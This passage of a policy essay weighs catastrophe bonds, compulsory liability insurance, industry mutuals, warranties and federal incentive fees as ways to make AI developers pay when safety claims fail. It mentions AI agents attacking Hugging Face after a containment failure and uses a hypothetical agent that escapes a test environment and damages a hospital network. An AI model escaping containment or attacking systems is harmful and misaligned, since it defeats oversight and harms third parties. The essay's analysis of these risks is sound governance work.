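On a smaller scale, though, a coupon can give a developer a stronger incentive than bearing the loss, because of the risk multiple. Suppose safety work cuts the yearly chance of the trigger from 2 percent to 1 percent. A developer with $100 million of its own money at stake would save an average of $1 million a year. If it had issued a $100 million bond instead, its coupon would fall from 12 percent to 6 percent under the formula above with a multiple of five, saving it $6 million a year. The coupon therefore gives the stronger incentive if it reflects more than a sixth of the real improvement.

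The coupon on a catastrophe bond may not reflect some kinds of care at all. The index used to set it can record whether a developer ran a standard test or hired an outside auditor, but it is much less likely to record whether engineers took a strange result seriously. A developer that bears its own losses has a reason to take both kinds of care, even when nobody is watching, whereas one that only pays a coupon has a reason to get a good score. It might do that by preparing for the index's questions.

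A bond could combine both incentives by making the developer keep part of the risk. For example, the developer might have to pay the first $50 million of any loss, using money already in escrow, and investors would cover the next $100 million. Reti and Weil don't require this, but it would address the main weakness of their proposal at a modest cost.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, also doubt that the bond market can price the risk by itself. Developers know far more about their models than investors do, so someone still has to carry out an expensive risk assessment before a bond is issued. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber insurance market. Reti and Weil think even a failed sale would be informative, because it would suggest that the danger is greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But it might mean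 only that investors didn't understand the contract.

### Investors who already own AI shares

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. An AI disaster bad enough to trigger a bond would probably also lower AI companies' share prices, so bondholders would lose money on the bond while their other investments were falling. Many of them are already heavily exposed to AI companies. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT.

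Reti and Weil acknowledge that this could deter buyers. They also see an opportunity for hedge funds, which could collect the coupon while betting against technology shares.

The hedge may cost most of what the bond earns. Suppose a fund buys $10 million of bonds with a 12 percent coupon and bets $5 million against AI shares. In a year without a disaster, the fund earns $1.2 million on the bonds. If AI shares rise 20 percent that year, it loses $1 million on the bet and keeps $200,000. If a disaster happens and AI shares fall 40 percent, the fund gains $2 million on the bet but loses the $10 million it put into bonds. Investors will therefore probably ask for a higher coupon, and the increase won't depend on how carefully a particular developer behaves.

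### Insurers as referees

Weil has since made a separate case for compulsory liability insurance. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) criticizes a popular plan for government-licensed private organizations to certify developers as safe. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such organizations. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot scheme.

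Developers would typically choose and pay the organizations that certify them. Weil compares these certifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were under pressure to be lenient because they competed for business from the firms whose securities they rated. A government could revoke a lax certifier's license, but to catch one it would need the technical expertise that it relies on certifiers to provide. Six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors by the end of 2026, and those auditors would have the same conflict of interest.

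The developer pays the insurer, but the insurer loses money if it approves a dangerous developer. It has to price the risk accurately, because it will lose money on claims if it charges too little and lose the customer if it charges too much. The government then has to set the minimum cover and check that insurers are solvent, but it doesn't have to judge which models are safe.

Supporters of private certification often point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on billions of electrical products. Weil argues that the example favors insurance. Fire insurers, who paid when buildings burned, backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, and it built its reputation while working for them. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but customers still create demand for safety because they might get an electric shock from what they buy. Many potential victims of AI aren't customers of the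 developer, so market demand for safety protects them much less.

This is a good argument for preferring an insurer to an auditor that the developer hires, at least for losses that the insurer expects to pay. The argument is much weaker for the worst disasters, as Weil concedes. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If a disaster of that size has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $1.6 billion a year. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $2 billion has an expected loss of only $200,000 a year, so the danger hardly affects the premium and the insurer has about as little reason to worry about it as an auditor would.

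Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones, with public oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect. Courts could also award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that the developer risked. Like a bond on a safety claim, these damages would cost the developer money before a catastrophe happened.

Weil also argues that insurers would indirectly reduce uninsurable dangers, because the precautions that prevent ordinary losses also reduce those dangers. These include better security against theft, stronger containment during testing and closer monitoring of agents. The attack on Hugging Face followed a containment failure that could also occur in a much worse accident. Weil's argument is convincing for escapes and thefts, but less so for biological weapons, since an insurer worried about hacked networks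 and false medical advice has little reason to ask about pathogens.

### A narrow mandate with a high limit

Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) deals with biological weapons by naming them in the mandate. More generally, Trout examines when insurance reduces harm overall. Insurance always creates some moral hazard, but an insurer can also prevent losses by inspecting customers, setting conditions and paying for safety research. When the prevention outweighs the moral hazard, Trout calls the result a net regulatory effect. He expects this effect mostly for catastrophes that injure people other than the customer, because companies have the weakest reasons to prevent those on their own.

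The details of the mandate matter a great deal. Trout first describes a bad mandate, which requires many AI companies to buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers compete for the business, exclude catastrophes where they can, and mostly wait for claims to come in before working out what to charge. The largest developers avoid the market by using pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, so their money stays within the group and no outsider examines them.

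The better version requires only the few developers at the frontier to buy insurance, and only for specified catastrophes. The policy limit must be about $2 billion or more, and the policy cannot exclude chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm or the failure of critical infrastructure. The insurer must have a high financial-strength rating and cannot be a pure captive.

Trout doubts that anyone would sell this policy today. Insurers told him that a few of them might offer hundreds of millions of dollars of cover at 6 to 10 percent of the limit per year, whereas typical cyber cover costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent. He expects insurers not to supply cover well above $500 million. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) suggests that insurers have already begun to withdraw, and proposes policies to rebuild the market.

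If insurers sold $2 billion of cover at those rates, a developer would pay $120 million to $200 million a year. A discount of two percentage points would be worth $40 million, enough to pay for about two weeks' delay to the billion-dollar model in the earlier example. That's twenty times the incentive from a $100 million catastrophe bond, because the cover is twenty times as large.

### What insurers can price

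Trout's evidence that insurers can price new catastrophes comes largely from cyber insurance. The 2017 NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums in claims that year. Life insurers, which had modeled pandemics, also coped fairly well with COVID-19. Business interruption insurers did badly because many hadn't considered that governments might close businesses for months. Trout concludes from cases like these that insurers can handle dangers they have identified but fail badly with those they haven't thought of.

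However, an insurer can collect enough in total premiums even when it charges every customer the wrong price. If two developers together cause $20 million of expected losses a year, the insurer breaks even, before its own costs, by charging each of them $10 million. This holds even if one developer causes $18 million of the losses and the other $2 million, but the equal charge gives neither a reason to improve. Trout acknowledges this, but replies that insurers can make cover conditional on specific safeguards, and that even a crude premium based on the size of a developer's operations would discourage the developer from deploying models too widely. He is probably right about the effect on deployment, but a premium based only on size would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one of the same size.

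Better estimates of the losses would help somewhat. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, recommend copying an exercise from the federal terrorism insurance program. Each year the Treasury Department describes an imaginary attack, and insurers must estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a cloud provider. In another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, estimated total losses exceeded $240 billion. The terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run. A similar exercise for AI would give insurers and bond investors something they now largely lack, estimates of how much a disaster might cost. It wouldn't estimate how likely the disaster is or which developer is most likely to cause it.

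### A mutual owned by the developers

Trout proposes that AI developers address the shortage of cover by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government would compel insurance companies to pool their money and offer the cover, though this cover would probably cost more. The American nuclear industry has both kinds of insurer. Plant operators own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and a pool of insurance companies runs American Nuclear Insurers.

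In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist present the mutual as a way for the industry to govern itself. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. They contrast this with lawsuits, which usually end in a settlement between lawyers without an expert inquiry into what went wrong.

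A mutual also changes who bears the loss. Suppose five developers own one in equal shares, it buys no outside cover, and a disaster at one of them costs $2 billion. Each developer pays $400 million. The developer that caused the disaster loses less than it would without insurance, but $400 million more than it would under a catastrophe bond. The other four lose $1.6 billion between them, so each developer has good reason to inspect the others beforehand. Developers also employ engineers who can recognize a badly run test, and most bond investors don't.

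The law could create a similar incentive without requiring insurance. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan for shared residual liability. If a developer couldn't cover the full cost of a disaster, its rivals would have to pay the rest. Each developer would then want to monitor the others, and they might form a mutual. The larger pool of money would also reduce the judgment-proof problem.

But members of a mutual share some interests that the public doesn't. In negligence cases, courts often judge a company's care against the usual practice in its industry. Trout observes that a monopoly insurer could therefore reduce its payouts by keeping industry standards low. He favors strict liability, which removes the benefit of low standards. A mandate that created a mutual but left negligence law in place might give developers an efficient way to agree to take less care.

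Several of the people making this case work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which stands to gain from it. Kvist and Dattani co-founded the company, and Kvist is its chief executive. AIUC develops the standards, audits and risk models that insurers would need, according to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist). Dattani also sits on the board of METR, one of the evaluators that Reti and Weil suggest as a source for their index. Trout is a research fellow at AIUC, but he states in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that he completed his research on mandates before joining and that the company did not fund it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has co-authors from insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI, although most of them did not necessarily endorse all of it. These interests are a reason to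 discount general assurances that insurers will find a way to price the risk, but they don't make the arguments wrong, and Trout in particular is frank about where insurance fails.

Even a mutual could not pay for a disaster on the scale of a pandemic. Trout and colleagues use the Price-Anderson Act as a model, which covers nuclear accidents in three layers. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement, with compulsory private insurance, a shared industry pool and federal reinsurance on top.

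A government that promises to pay for the largest losses can create moral hazard of its own. There is some evidence that the terrorism insurance program, which Trout and colleagues call "a straight subsidy", has done so. They propose that the government ask for something in return, such as premiums or minimum security. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks. Private evaluators cannot produce these scores, which would help insurers charge more to cover more dangerous models.

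## The case for warranties and incentive fees in purchase contracts

A legislature would probably have to require the bonds and insurance discussed so far, because few developers would buy enough of either by choice. But a purchase contract needs only a buyer and a seller who agree. A government department or a bank that spends heavily on AI can ask a developer to put its safety claims into the contract and to pay if they prove false, and courts will enforce the promise under existing contract law. The buyer also knows what it wants the model for, so it can pick a narrower claim than a regulator writing rules for everyone could.

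### Why a careful seller can promise more

A warranty costs a seller less if its product rarely fails. For example, a hospital might gain $10 million from an AI system that works but only $4 million from one that fails. Under a full warranty, the seller would pay the hospital the $6 million difference after a failure. The seller would expect to pay $60,000 per sale if its system fails 1 percent of the time and $300,000 if it fails 5 percent of the time.

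Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed how this difference protects a buyer who cannot inspect the product. Suppose the only seller knows how often its system fails. It could charge the hospital $10 million with a full warranty, and the hospital would break even whatever happened. Instead, it offers the system for $9.8 million without a warranty. A seller with the reliable system would never propose this, because it would earn $9.94 million on average by selling with the warranty. A seller with the unreliable system would earn only $9.7 million on average with the warranty, so it would prefer to sell without one at $9.8 million. The hospital therefore concludes that the system is the unreliable one, worth $9.7 million on average, and refuses to pay $9.8 million.

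The seller in this model therefore offers a full warranty whether its product is good or bad. The buyer can't tell from the warranty which it is, but doesn't need to know, because the seller pays for the failures. Grossman contrasts this with the signaling theory of the economist Michael Spence, in which better sellers offer bigger warranties and buyers learn from experience what a big warranty indicates. Grossman's buyers don't need that experience, because they can simply ask why a seller would offer less than a full warranty. His theory suits AI, since each model is new and only a few companies sell the most capable ones.

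Grossman also distinguishes claims that someone can check after the sale from qualities that are too expensive to check. A jeweler can guarantee a diamond's weight directly. A carmaker can't prove that it built a car well, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. A developer could guarantee a safeguard's block rate directly, because a laboratory can measure it. The care that went into training a model is harder to check, so the buyer would need a warranty against some visible failure, such as an agent deleting the buyer's records. Neither approach works for a safety case's estimate of the overall probability of catastrophe, because nobody can measure that probability directly and the only visible failure would be the catastrophe.

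By this reasoning, customers should distrust any developer that won't back its claims with money. In AI that would mean distrusting nearly all of them, but a developer could have two innocent reasons to refuse. First, the reasoning assumes that sellers know the quality of their products, and developers often don't know how safe their models are. Second, it assumes that a seller with many customers can predict its average payout because only a few products fail at a time. In AI, a new attack method could defeat the same safeguard for every customer in the same week. A developer that had given 1,000 customers a $6 million warranty each could then owe $6 billion at once, and even a careful developer might refuse to take that risk.

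Coricelli and Luini point out in *Double Moral Hazard* that better ordinary products don't always come with better warranties. A missing warranty is therefore a reason for a buyer to ask questions, but only weak evidence that an AI model is unsafe.

### When the buyer stops being careful

A full warranty can also make the buyer careless. The hospital's staff affect how often its system fails by deciding whether to check outputs and how much access to give an agent. The hospital saves money by skipping those checks if the developer pays for every failure, but a developer that pays for none has less reason to build a reliable system. In *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, Cooper and Ross (1985) used this two-sided problem to explain why most warranties cover only part of the buyer's loss.

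Suppose the developer and the hospital can each spend $100,000 to cut the chance of a $6 million failure by 4 percentage points. Each precaution is worth taking, since it prevents an average loss of $240,000. The developer will take its precaution only if the warranty pays more than $2.5 million. The hospital will take its own only if it still bears more than $2.5 million of the loss, so the warranty has to pay less than $3.5 million. Both will therefore take precautions if the warranty pays between $2.5 million and $3.5 million. In Cooper and Ross's model, where each side chooses how much care to take, splitting the loss usually leads both to take less care than would be best for them jointly.

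*An Intertemporal Model of Warranties* (Cooper and Ross, 1988) explains why warranties tend to run out long before the product does. The seller chooses the product's quality once, while the buyer chooses how carefully to treat it every day. A full warranty for a short period therefore makes the seller pay for poor quality and soon returns the risk to the buyer. Coricelli and Luini think this result depends too much on the difference in timing. That difference is smaller for AI, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can change it at any time. A warranty that covered only the first three months would not cover a safeguard that the developer weakened in the fourth, so it makes more sense for the warranty to last as long as the service.

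Under its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI defends business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, unless the customer disabled or ignored the relevant filtering or safety features. A safety warranty could include the same condition to guard against careless buyers, but the developer could then dispute whether the buyer had met it after every failure. The buyer could avoid this dispute by tying payment to an outside laboratory's test of the developer's standard product, because the buyer's actions can't affect the result.

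### What developers promise now

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers take the service "as is", with no warranty that outputs are accurate, and must check for themselves whether outputs suit their purpose. Anthropic's liability for most failures is capped at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, even if Anthropic was negligent. Anthropic accepts no liability for lost profits or lost data.

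OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement has a similar limit but contains one real warranty, that the services will match their documentation in all material respects. The agreement defines documentation to include what OpenAI publishes, so a customer might argue that the warranty covers a block rate in a public safety report. Even if the customer won that argument, one that paid $2 million a year and lost $50 million could normally recover no more than $2 million, unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent or had acted wilfully.

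Both companies promise far more on copyright. If someone sues a business customer because a model's output infringes their intellectual property, the developer will defend the case and pay the damages, and the 12-month limit doesn't apply. This risk can be expensive. Allen notes that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case of its own. Developers probably offer the protection because many businesses would otherwise hesitate to use what the models produce. This supports the case for relying on buyers, since developers will accept an open-ended liability when enough customers want it. But these indemnities don't apply when a model injures someone or helps with a cyberattack.

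Customers haven't yet won a comparable promise on safety. According to Allen, large companies routinely accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because only a handful of developers sell frontier models and the alternative is to go without. This is the main weakness in relying on buyers alone. A very large buyer could still try to negotiate better terms. In OpenAI's agreement, the order form for a particular sale overrides the standard terms, so the two sides could write a safety warranty and a higher limit there. A government would have to negotiate these too, because the standard agreement gives it only the same rights as every other customer.

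### Guarantees with an insurer behind them

If the developer won't give a warranty, a customer or a smaller vendor can buy something similar from an insurer. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. As Allen describes, Munich Re and the customer agree on an accuracy or error rate for a particular AI system, and Munich Re pays if the system does worse. Armilla AI's cover, backed by two syndicates at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, includes false output and breaches of regulations.

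AIUC, where Trout works, links its insurance to its own standard, AIUC-1, which sets requirements for AI agents in areas such as security, reliability and harmful output. One of its policyholders is ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. Of the products on sale, this insurance comes closest to putting money behind a safety claim, but it is aimed at businesses that sell or use agents, and its coverage limit is tiny compared with the losses from a catastrophe.

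| Promise | What makes it pay | Limit | Does it cover safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's documentation warranty | The service materially departs from its documentation | Usually 12 months of fees | Only if the documentation contains a safety claim |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's copyright indemnities | Someone sues the customer for infringement | None | No, only intellectual property |
| Munich Re's aiSure | The system misses an agreed accuracy or error rate | Agreed in each policy | No, only accuracy |
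| Armilla's policy | Underperformance, false output or a regulatory breach | $25 million | Partly, through regulatory breaches |
| AIUC's policy | Losses from the failure of an insured agent | $50 million | Partly, for agents |

Trout attributes demand for this kind of insurance to a lack of trust. Young AI companies want to sell to cautious businesses that can't assess a new product, and a warranty or proof of insurance gives those businesses some reassurance. How much it should reassure them depends on what the insurer knows. Grossman thought it very important for the seller to provide the cover, because the terms would then vary by seller. An insurer could take the seller's place only if it knew which sellers were good and charged them accordingly. Munich Re came close to this in at least one case, when it evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring the tool's performance.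 If an insurer charges every vendor the same premium, proof of insurance shows buyers only that the vendor could afford the premium.

An insurer could adapt aiSure to a safety claim by replacing the accuracy rate with a block rate. The policy would be harder to price, because a tool that screens mortgage applications receives similar applications from month to month, whereas attackers search for whatever a safeguard misses and share what they find. The insurer would have to keep retesting the safeguard with new attacks, and would probably lose money if it relied on the developer's original figures.

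### Tying profit to results

Government buyers have another method, which puts the developer's profit at risk. The ordinary federal incentive fee rewards a contractor for controlling costs:

fee = target fee + contractor's share × (target cost − actual cost),

with a minimum and a maximum fee. If the target cost is $100 million, the target fee $7 million and the contractor's share 20 percent, a contractor that spends $110 million earns $5 million, and one that spends $90 million earns $9 million. With a minimum of $3 million, the contractor reaches the floor at $120 million. Any overspending beyond that costs it nothing.

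A buyer can add a part that depends on a safety result. Take a $200 million contract, which is the ceiling that the Defense Department set for its agreements with each of four AI developers in July 2025. The developer earns $8 million of its fee only if an outside laboratory confirms its safety claim. If it cuts back on testing and so raises the chance of failure by 4 percentage points, it loses on average

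4% × $8 million = $320,000.

The $320,000 is a weak deterrent, because in the earlier bond example the care that lowered the risk by the same 4 points cost $40 million. A developer whose next model will earn $1 billion a year in profit would make $320,000 in less than three hours, so it would not delay a release for the fee.

The incentive is stronger if the buyer also pays for the testing. Under a fixed price, the developer bears the full cost, so the $8 million fee justifies at most $320,000 of extra tests. Under the cost formula above, each extra dollar of testing lowers the fee by 20 cents and the government pays the rest, so the same fee justifies up to $1.6 million of tests. If the contract reimburses safety testing in full and leaves it out of the cost target, the developer gives up only staff and time, and even a modest fee may justify the tests.

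The buyer has to arrange this deliberately, because federal rules have generally required a cost incentive or constraint alongside any performance incentive. A developer that skips $5 million of testing on the contract above gains $1 million through the cost formula and expects to lose $320,000 through the safety fee, so overall it profits from testing less. To reverse that, the buyer would have to set the safety fee above $25 million or keep the testing budget separate.

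Buyers could also act together. If 125 of them each tied $8 million to the same laboratory test, one false claim would cost the developer $1 billion, and the $40 million spent on care would start to pay for itself. Contracts have an advantage here over a single large bond, because each buyer risks little and the developer posts no capital in advance. But a mistaken test result would also cost the developer the full $1 billion.

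An award fee suits kinds of care that no test measures, such as engineers promptly reporting a strange result. Officials who follow the work send their assessments to a board, and the contractor may add its own account. The board recommends a rating, and a senior official decides the fee. The usual federal scale gives 91 to 100 percent of the available fee for "excellent" work, no more than 50 percent for "satisfactory" work, and nothing for work below that. Of the $8 million above, a developer that merely met its obligations would earn at most $4 million, and it couldn't recover the rest in a later period.

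The government alone decides the award fee, so the developer can't delay the result by arguing over a formula. The Energy Department uses award fees with the contractors that run its nuclear weapons laboratories. The award-fee board still depends on what the developer lets it see, and officials who backed a project may be reluctant to give it a bad rating.

Most AI customers buy a subscription or pay for what they use, with no separate fee. They could get much the same effect as such a fee by withholding part of the price until the model passes its test.

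### What federal buyers already charge for

The Trump administration has already used purchasing terms to make AI vendors pay when an assurance fails, though the assurance concerned political bias. In July 2025, Executive Order 14319 on "woke AI" required agencies to buy only large language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Each new contract must also require the vendor to pay decommissioning costs if the agency ends the contract because the vendor breached it and did not fix the breach within a reasonable time (Federal Register, 2025).

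That December, the budget director told agencies how to carry out the order (Vought, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, 2025). Agencies must treat the two principles as essential terms of the contract, so they can terminate it if the vendor breaches them (Meltzer Center, *AI Meets DEI*). The law firm Crowell & Moring has therefore advised vendors to study the new clauses (*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, 2025).

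This is close to a warranty on how a model behaves, and it required no new act of Congress. But the vendor pays the cost of removing its model, which has little to do with the harm done. Removal might cost very little for a chatbot and a great deal for a model built into dozens of systems. The agency also has to judge bias, which is much harder to measure than a block rate. The order lets the budget office make exceptions for national security systems, where a failed safeguard could be especially dangerous. Still, an administration that can charge vendors for bias could use the same clause to charge them when a safeguard fails its test.

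The False Claims Act, an older law, puts far more money at risk. A contractor that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid by the federal government owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A whistleblower can bring the case and keep a share of the money, which is useful because a developer's staff will often be the first to learn that a safety claim is false.

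The Justice Department has applied the act to false assurances about cybersecurity. MORSECORP, a defense contractor, reported a score of 104 for its security controls, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant later told MORSECORP that the true score was −142, and the company took nearly a year to correct the figure. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. Four months later Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold agencies gene-sequencing machines with security weaknesses. The Justice Department maintained that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine.

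These are probably the best precedents for making a developer pay for a false safety claim. MORSECORP gave its buyer a security score that an outsider found was wrong, and the company paid without anyone having to show that a hacker had exploited its weaker security. Pieces Technologies paid nothing in Texas over its disputed hallucination rate, but Texas was enforcing consumer law on behalf of other buyers. An agency that wants to use the act against an AI developer should make the safety claim an essential term of the contract, because the government has to show that the false statement mattered to its decision to pay.

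But the act doesn't cover honest mistakes. A developer that tested its safeguard reasonably well and turned out to be wrong would owe nothing under the act but would have to pay under a warranty. The act is also slow to take effect. MORSECORP settled four years after it reported its score.

### People outside the contract

A contract protects the people who sign it, and OpenAI's services agreement expressly denies any rights to third parties. Someone harmed by the model's output can still sue OpenAI, but the customer may have to pay, because the agreement requires customers to cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over their "content", which includes the output. This obligation has no cap, while OpenAI's liability to the customer for most failures is capped at a year's fees.

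A government buyer could do better, because it can bargain on behalf of others. It could have the developer pay any forfeited fee into a fund for victims, or demand a warranty that covers harm to the public. The sums would still depend on what the government was buying. An $8 million fee would be tiny compared with the cost of a biological attack, and a developer that sold nothing to the government would owe nothing.

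Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's agents attacked it. According to Allen, Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for a full log of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power to help the wider community defend itself, and OpenAI has not agreed. OpenAI was still testing the models involved, so even a customer with a strong warranty might have had no claim.

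## The case against: failure is hard to prove and payment comes too late

Bonds, insurance, warranties and incentive fees depend on someone establishing that a safety claim was false. Skeptics doubt that this will happen often, or soon enough to change what a developer does. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*. Daniel Schwarcz is a law professor who studies insurance, and Josephine Wolff studies cybersecurity policy and has written a history of cyber insurance. They conclude that only rules that apply before any harm occurs are likely to change much about how developers test and protect their models.

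### How liability turns into premiums

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that when the law makes developers pay for more of the harm they cause, developers buy more insurance, so insurers end up deciding which precautions to require and what to charge. That makes AI safer only if insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones, and Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers usually can't. Companies have strong reasons to hide their failures, so most incidents that become public are ones that nobody could conceal. Even a complete record would go out of date quickly. There is little agreement on which safeguards work, and most insurers don't employ people who could inspect a frontier model. An insurer that hired them might lose customers to a rival that asked fewer questions. Premiums would therefore be based on a company's size and sector, as they mostly are in cyber insurance, and a developer that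 spent more on safety wouldn't get a lower premium.

The insurer would still want to pay fewer claims. Schwarcz and Wolff expect it to do this by limiting its customers' liability, for example by bringing in lawyers early to keep an investigation's findings out of court. In cyber insurance, those lawyers sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place when an attack succeeded. This would be a more serious problem than weak incentives, because insurance could leave everyone knowing less about why systems fail.

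Some of this doesn't apply to a performance bond. A surety would find a developer as hard to assess as an insurer would, but the developer has to repay the surety for any claim it pays, so it still has a reason to be careful. Schwarcz and Wolff also accept that insurers can sell narrow performance guarantees, such as Munich Re's policy on error rates, though they don't think these cover the dangers that worry people most. Even with a bond, someone still has to show that the safety claim it covers failed.

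### Tracing the harm and collecting in time

Suppose an attacker uses a model to find a flaw in a company's software and write the code that exploits it. The company can recover the code but not the conversation that produced it, so it may never learn that the attacker used AI, let alone which developer's model it was. If the company does find out, it still has to show that the attack would have failed without the model's help.

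Fault is also hard to prove. Geistfeld (2026) reports in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many legal scholars think AI systems are so opaque that victims usually won't be able to prove carelessness or a defect. They therefore favor strict liability. Geistfeld warns that this could raise the cost of insurance enough to hurt the people it is meant to protect. Strict liability also doesn't help victims who can't identify the model that harmed them.

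Delay weakens the threat of payment even when the victim wins. MORSECORP, for example, took four years to settle. If a developer can earn 15 percent a year on its money, a $1 billion payment due in four years costs it only about $570 million today. A cash bond largely avoids this problem because a trustee already holds the money. The developer can't use that money during a dispute, so it has less reason to drag the case out.

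The judgment-proof problem is most severe for the worst harms. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance. The article recommends punitive damages, but a court can award those only after it has found the developer liable for something, and no court would exist after a disaster that ended civilization.

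Insurers prefer losses with a definite time, place, amount and cause. Trout concedes that insurance will always struggle with harms that are thinly spread, slow to appear or impossible to trace. These are strong objections to relying on compensation after a disaster, but weaker ones to a bond on a safety claim, which can pay out before anyone is hurt.

### Whether money crowds out rules

In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials and insurers hoped insurers would learn from claims which defenses worked and use discounts to spread those defenses faster than a regulator could. Schwarcz and Wolff say this never happened, and that the government put off collecting the data itself while it waited. In 2022, ten years after that meeting, President Biden signed a law on reporting cyber incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff fear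 that legislators who expect insurers to deal with AI will wait just as long before requiring tests, audits and incident reports.

Trout calls this worry well warranted and says a complete answer would need its own paper. He argues briefly that private supervision sometimes helps public supervision. The threat of government intervention can make private supervisors more effective, and partnerships between companies and agencies can pool incident reports. Insurers also helped develop the airbag and then lobbied to make it compulsory. Trout adds that a government agency would have just as much trouble judging AI risk, since nearly all the expertise is in the industry. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that regulators face many of the same difficulties, but point out that regulators can at least compel companies to report.

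Trout's examples show that insurance and regulation can coexist. But cyber insurance is the closer precedent for AI, and in that case the government did wait. The easiest protection is to require incident reports alongside any bond or insurance, because without reports neither would pay out very often. A regulator should also be able to block a release after a failed test. If losing the bond were the only consequence, a developer might treat it as a fee, as some mining companies did.

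### What would make the money move

Developers often phrase their safety claims in ways that can't be disproved, so they can safely stake any sum on them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, describes what companies publish about losing control of their models as "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Cotra would prefer outsiders to produce and publish much more evidence instead of checking such claims.

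A bond therefore needs a trigger that is more definite than the claims developers usually make. There are three main kinds of trigger. To compare them, suppose a developer has posted a $100 million bond, and one of its agents escapes from a test environment and does $60 million of damage to a hospital's network.

With a court-award trigger, the bond pays once a court orders the developer to compensate someone. The hospital might collect its $60 million four or five years later. This is probably the most accurate method, since a judge hears both sides on what happened and what it cost. But the developer loses nothing for an escape that does no damage. And if the developer settles, the bond may pay nothing unless its terms also count settlements.

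A measured-event trigger depends on an agreed measurement. For example, the bond might pay if network logs show that an agent reached any computer outside the test environment. Payment could then take weeks rather than years, and the developer would have a strong reason to prevent escapes. But the bond would pay the full $100 million after a harmless escape, and nothing if a customer's agent did damage without escaping. The logs also have to be stored where the developer can't edit them.

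Some hurricane bonds pay out when an industry index, an independent estimate of losses across the whole industry, passes a threshold. One company can't trigger the payment by exaggerating its own losses. If the threshold for AI were $1 billion a year, the hospital's $60 million loss would be far too small to trigger payment, yet the developer could lose its bond over an accident at a rival. Its own care would also make little difference, since a developer responsible for a tenth of the industry's losses would lower the index by only 5 percent if it halved its own. Whoever compiled the index would still have to decide which losses AI had caused, the same problem victims face in court.

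Tying payment to a measured event is the best choice for deterrence, because it is fast and can release the money before a disaster. It is much worse at matching money to victims. A bond could use a measured event to move the money into a fund, and then a court to decide who gets it.

### Why courts refuse to enforce penalties

A payment that falls due without any harm may be unenforceable. Two parties can agree in advance on the damages for a breach of contract, but courts won't enforce a sum that serves to punish. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, allows a fixed sum only if it is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. It applies the same principle to bonds, where a penalty is unenforceable to the extent that it exceeds the loss from the broken promise.

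This is because contract law aims only to compensate the disappointed party. If breaking a promise saves a seller $50 million and costs the buyer $10 million, the seller can pay the buyer $10 million and still be $40 million better off. A $100 million penalty would force the seller to perform anyway, leaving the two of them $40 million worse off in total. A large penalty also gives the buyer a reason to hope for a breach, or even to cause one.

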